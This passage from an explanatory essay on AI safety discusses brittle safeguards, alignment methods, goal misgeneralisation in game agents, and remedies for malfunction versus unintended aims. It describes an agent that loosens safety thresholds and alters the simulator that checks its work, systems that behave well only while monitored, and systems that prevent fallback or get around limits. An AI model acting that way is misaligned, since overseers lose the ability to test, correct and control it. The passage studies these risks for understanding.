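The danger depends on how developers use the helper. A model gains directly from the helper's mistakes if it trains on the helper's scores, but gains little from them if it learns by imitating examples. A safety check at the end of training seems safer because it doesn't directly reward the model for passing, but a company is unlikely to abandon an expensive model after one failed check, and will probably adjust the training and try again. If a dangerous model has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing each time, it has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

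Brittle safeguards also make misuse easier. Narayanan and Kapoor call models' trained refusals "extremely brittle" and doubt that anyone can fix them, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A persuasive email, for example, may be an advertisement or an attempt to steal a password. They therefore put more faith in defences outside the model, such as email filters. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, however, Schneier (2023) expects attackers to usually get in through ordinary insecure software rather than mathematical attacks on the model.

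Developers may combine several imperfect safeguards in the hope that at least one will work. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines the extent to which different methods for giving AI systems the right aims could fail for the same reason.

Dung and Mai examined whether each of seven alignment methods might fail under seven conditions. The methods that are easiest to use with today's models rely on feedback from people or from other models, and they share almost all their weaknesses. For example, all of them could fail if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, or if narrow fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment.

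Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that hides its aims. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, so it depends less on anyone's ability to judge answers. Together they would cover almost all seven conditions, if developers could make both work in one system. Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by reasoning about each method rather than measuring failures, and they call the analysis exploratory.

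The argument that brittleness mainly amplifies other risks is strong when an attacker or a training process exploits a weakness. It doesn't explain the Uber crash or the energy-grid agent that misreads a sensor, since nothing exploits a weakness in either case. Gleave worries less about the main system, reasoning that a brittle system with good aims might not be dangerous, especially if it could improve itself and repair the flaw. But that assumes it could make the repair before a serious accident.

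### When the ability survives and the aim does not

Some failures fit both categories. In goal misgeneralisation, a system in a new setting keeps its skills but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with agents trained to play simple video games. In one game, the agent had to run through an obstacle course to reach a coin, which was always at the end of the course during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end.

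The researchers found the same thing in a maze where the agent earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the agent still tended to go to the corner.

Suppose the maze is a ten-by-ten grid and the agent starts at the bottom left. Ignoring the walls, the shortest route to the top right corner passes through 19 squares, counting both ends. If the cheese is always in that corner during training, an agent that seeks the corner earns exactly as much reward as one that seeks the cheese, so training can't favour the right aim. If the cheese is placed at random after training, the agent that seeks the corner happens to come across it about 19 per cent of the time.

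Now suppose the developers put the cheese in a random square in one training maze out of 20. The agent that seeks the corner succeeds in about 96 per cent of the training mazes, and the agent that seeks the cheese succeeds in all of them. Training now favours the agent that seeks the cheese, but only slightly. This is the problem of underspecification again, except that here the data leave the system's aim open.

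An agent that pursues the corner is misaligned by the definitions used so far. But a distribution shift triggers the behaviour, and more varied training data is a standard remedy for brittleness. Researchers classify such cases in different ways. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss "competent errors" under robustness, such as a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight but picks the wrong destination. Dung and Mai treat dangerous generalisation as an alignment problem, and judge that six of the seven methods they assess are vulnerable to it.

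It can also be hard to tell whether the agent has a goal at all. Perhaps the agent in the obstacle course has only learned to keep moving right, which would be closer to the digger wasp's routine. One way to find out is to block its usual route. If it finds another way to the same place, it can reasonably be described as pursuing a goal. If it keeps pushing against the barrier, it is probably following a habit. The difference matters for safety because a system that works around obstacles may also work around a safeguard.

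### How the remedies differ

One test for a distinct risk is whether it needs different remedies. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* separates defining a system's purpose from checking that the system works as specified. The first roughly addresses misalignment, and the second malfunction. Both are needed because a system can pass every check against a specification that leaves out something important, or malfunction even when its specification is perfect.

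The same remedies can help with both problems, but not equally:

| Remedy | Against a malfunction | Against an unintended aim |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in changed conditions | Finds failures if the tests resemble later use | Less reliable if the system behaves differently under test |
| A backup of different design | Helps if the two fail independently | Helps unless the backup shares the aim or cooperates |
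| Falling back to a safe state | Works if something detects the failure in time | Works unless the system prevents it |
| Limits on what the system controls | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage until the system gets around them |
| Better objectives and training feedback | Little help | Address the cause |

In the energy-grid example, a simple check on units would catch the misread sensor. A second controller that measures power in another way might also catch it, and if the two disagreed, the grid could return to its previous settings. These safeguards would not reliably stop the competent agent that loosens safety thresholds to reduce the outage count, since its readings are correct and it may alter the simulator that tests its work. To stop it, the developers would have to change what it is rewarded for, or prevent it from changing the thresholds and the simulator.

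Tests are less reliable for detecting unintended aims than for detecting brittleness, because a system with unintended aims may behave well only while someone is watching. This doesn't require much intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe simple digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" when a monitor was checking them and behaved differently afterwards. A system that misreads its sensors has no tendency to hide the error, although the error may still be too rare for tests to find.

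*Summary of ML Safety Course* divides the work similarly, using flu as an analogy. Alignment reduces the hazard itself, like reducing the amount of flu in circulation. Robustness makes a system less vulnerable, as good health does for a person, and monitoring reduces exposure, like having less contact with people who carry the virus. The division is less tidy in practice, because a more robust reward model also improves a system's aims, and limits on access work whatever the cause of the failure, as in the Replit case.

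Backups and fallback procedures still require substantial work that giving systems better goals wouldn't replace. But a fallback needs a safe state to return to. A driverless car can usually pull over, and a power grid can return to its previous settings. A missile-warning system has no equally safe default, because switching it off leaves a country unable to detect an attack, and its rivals might take the shutdown as preparation for war.
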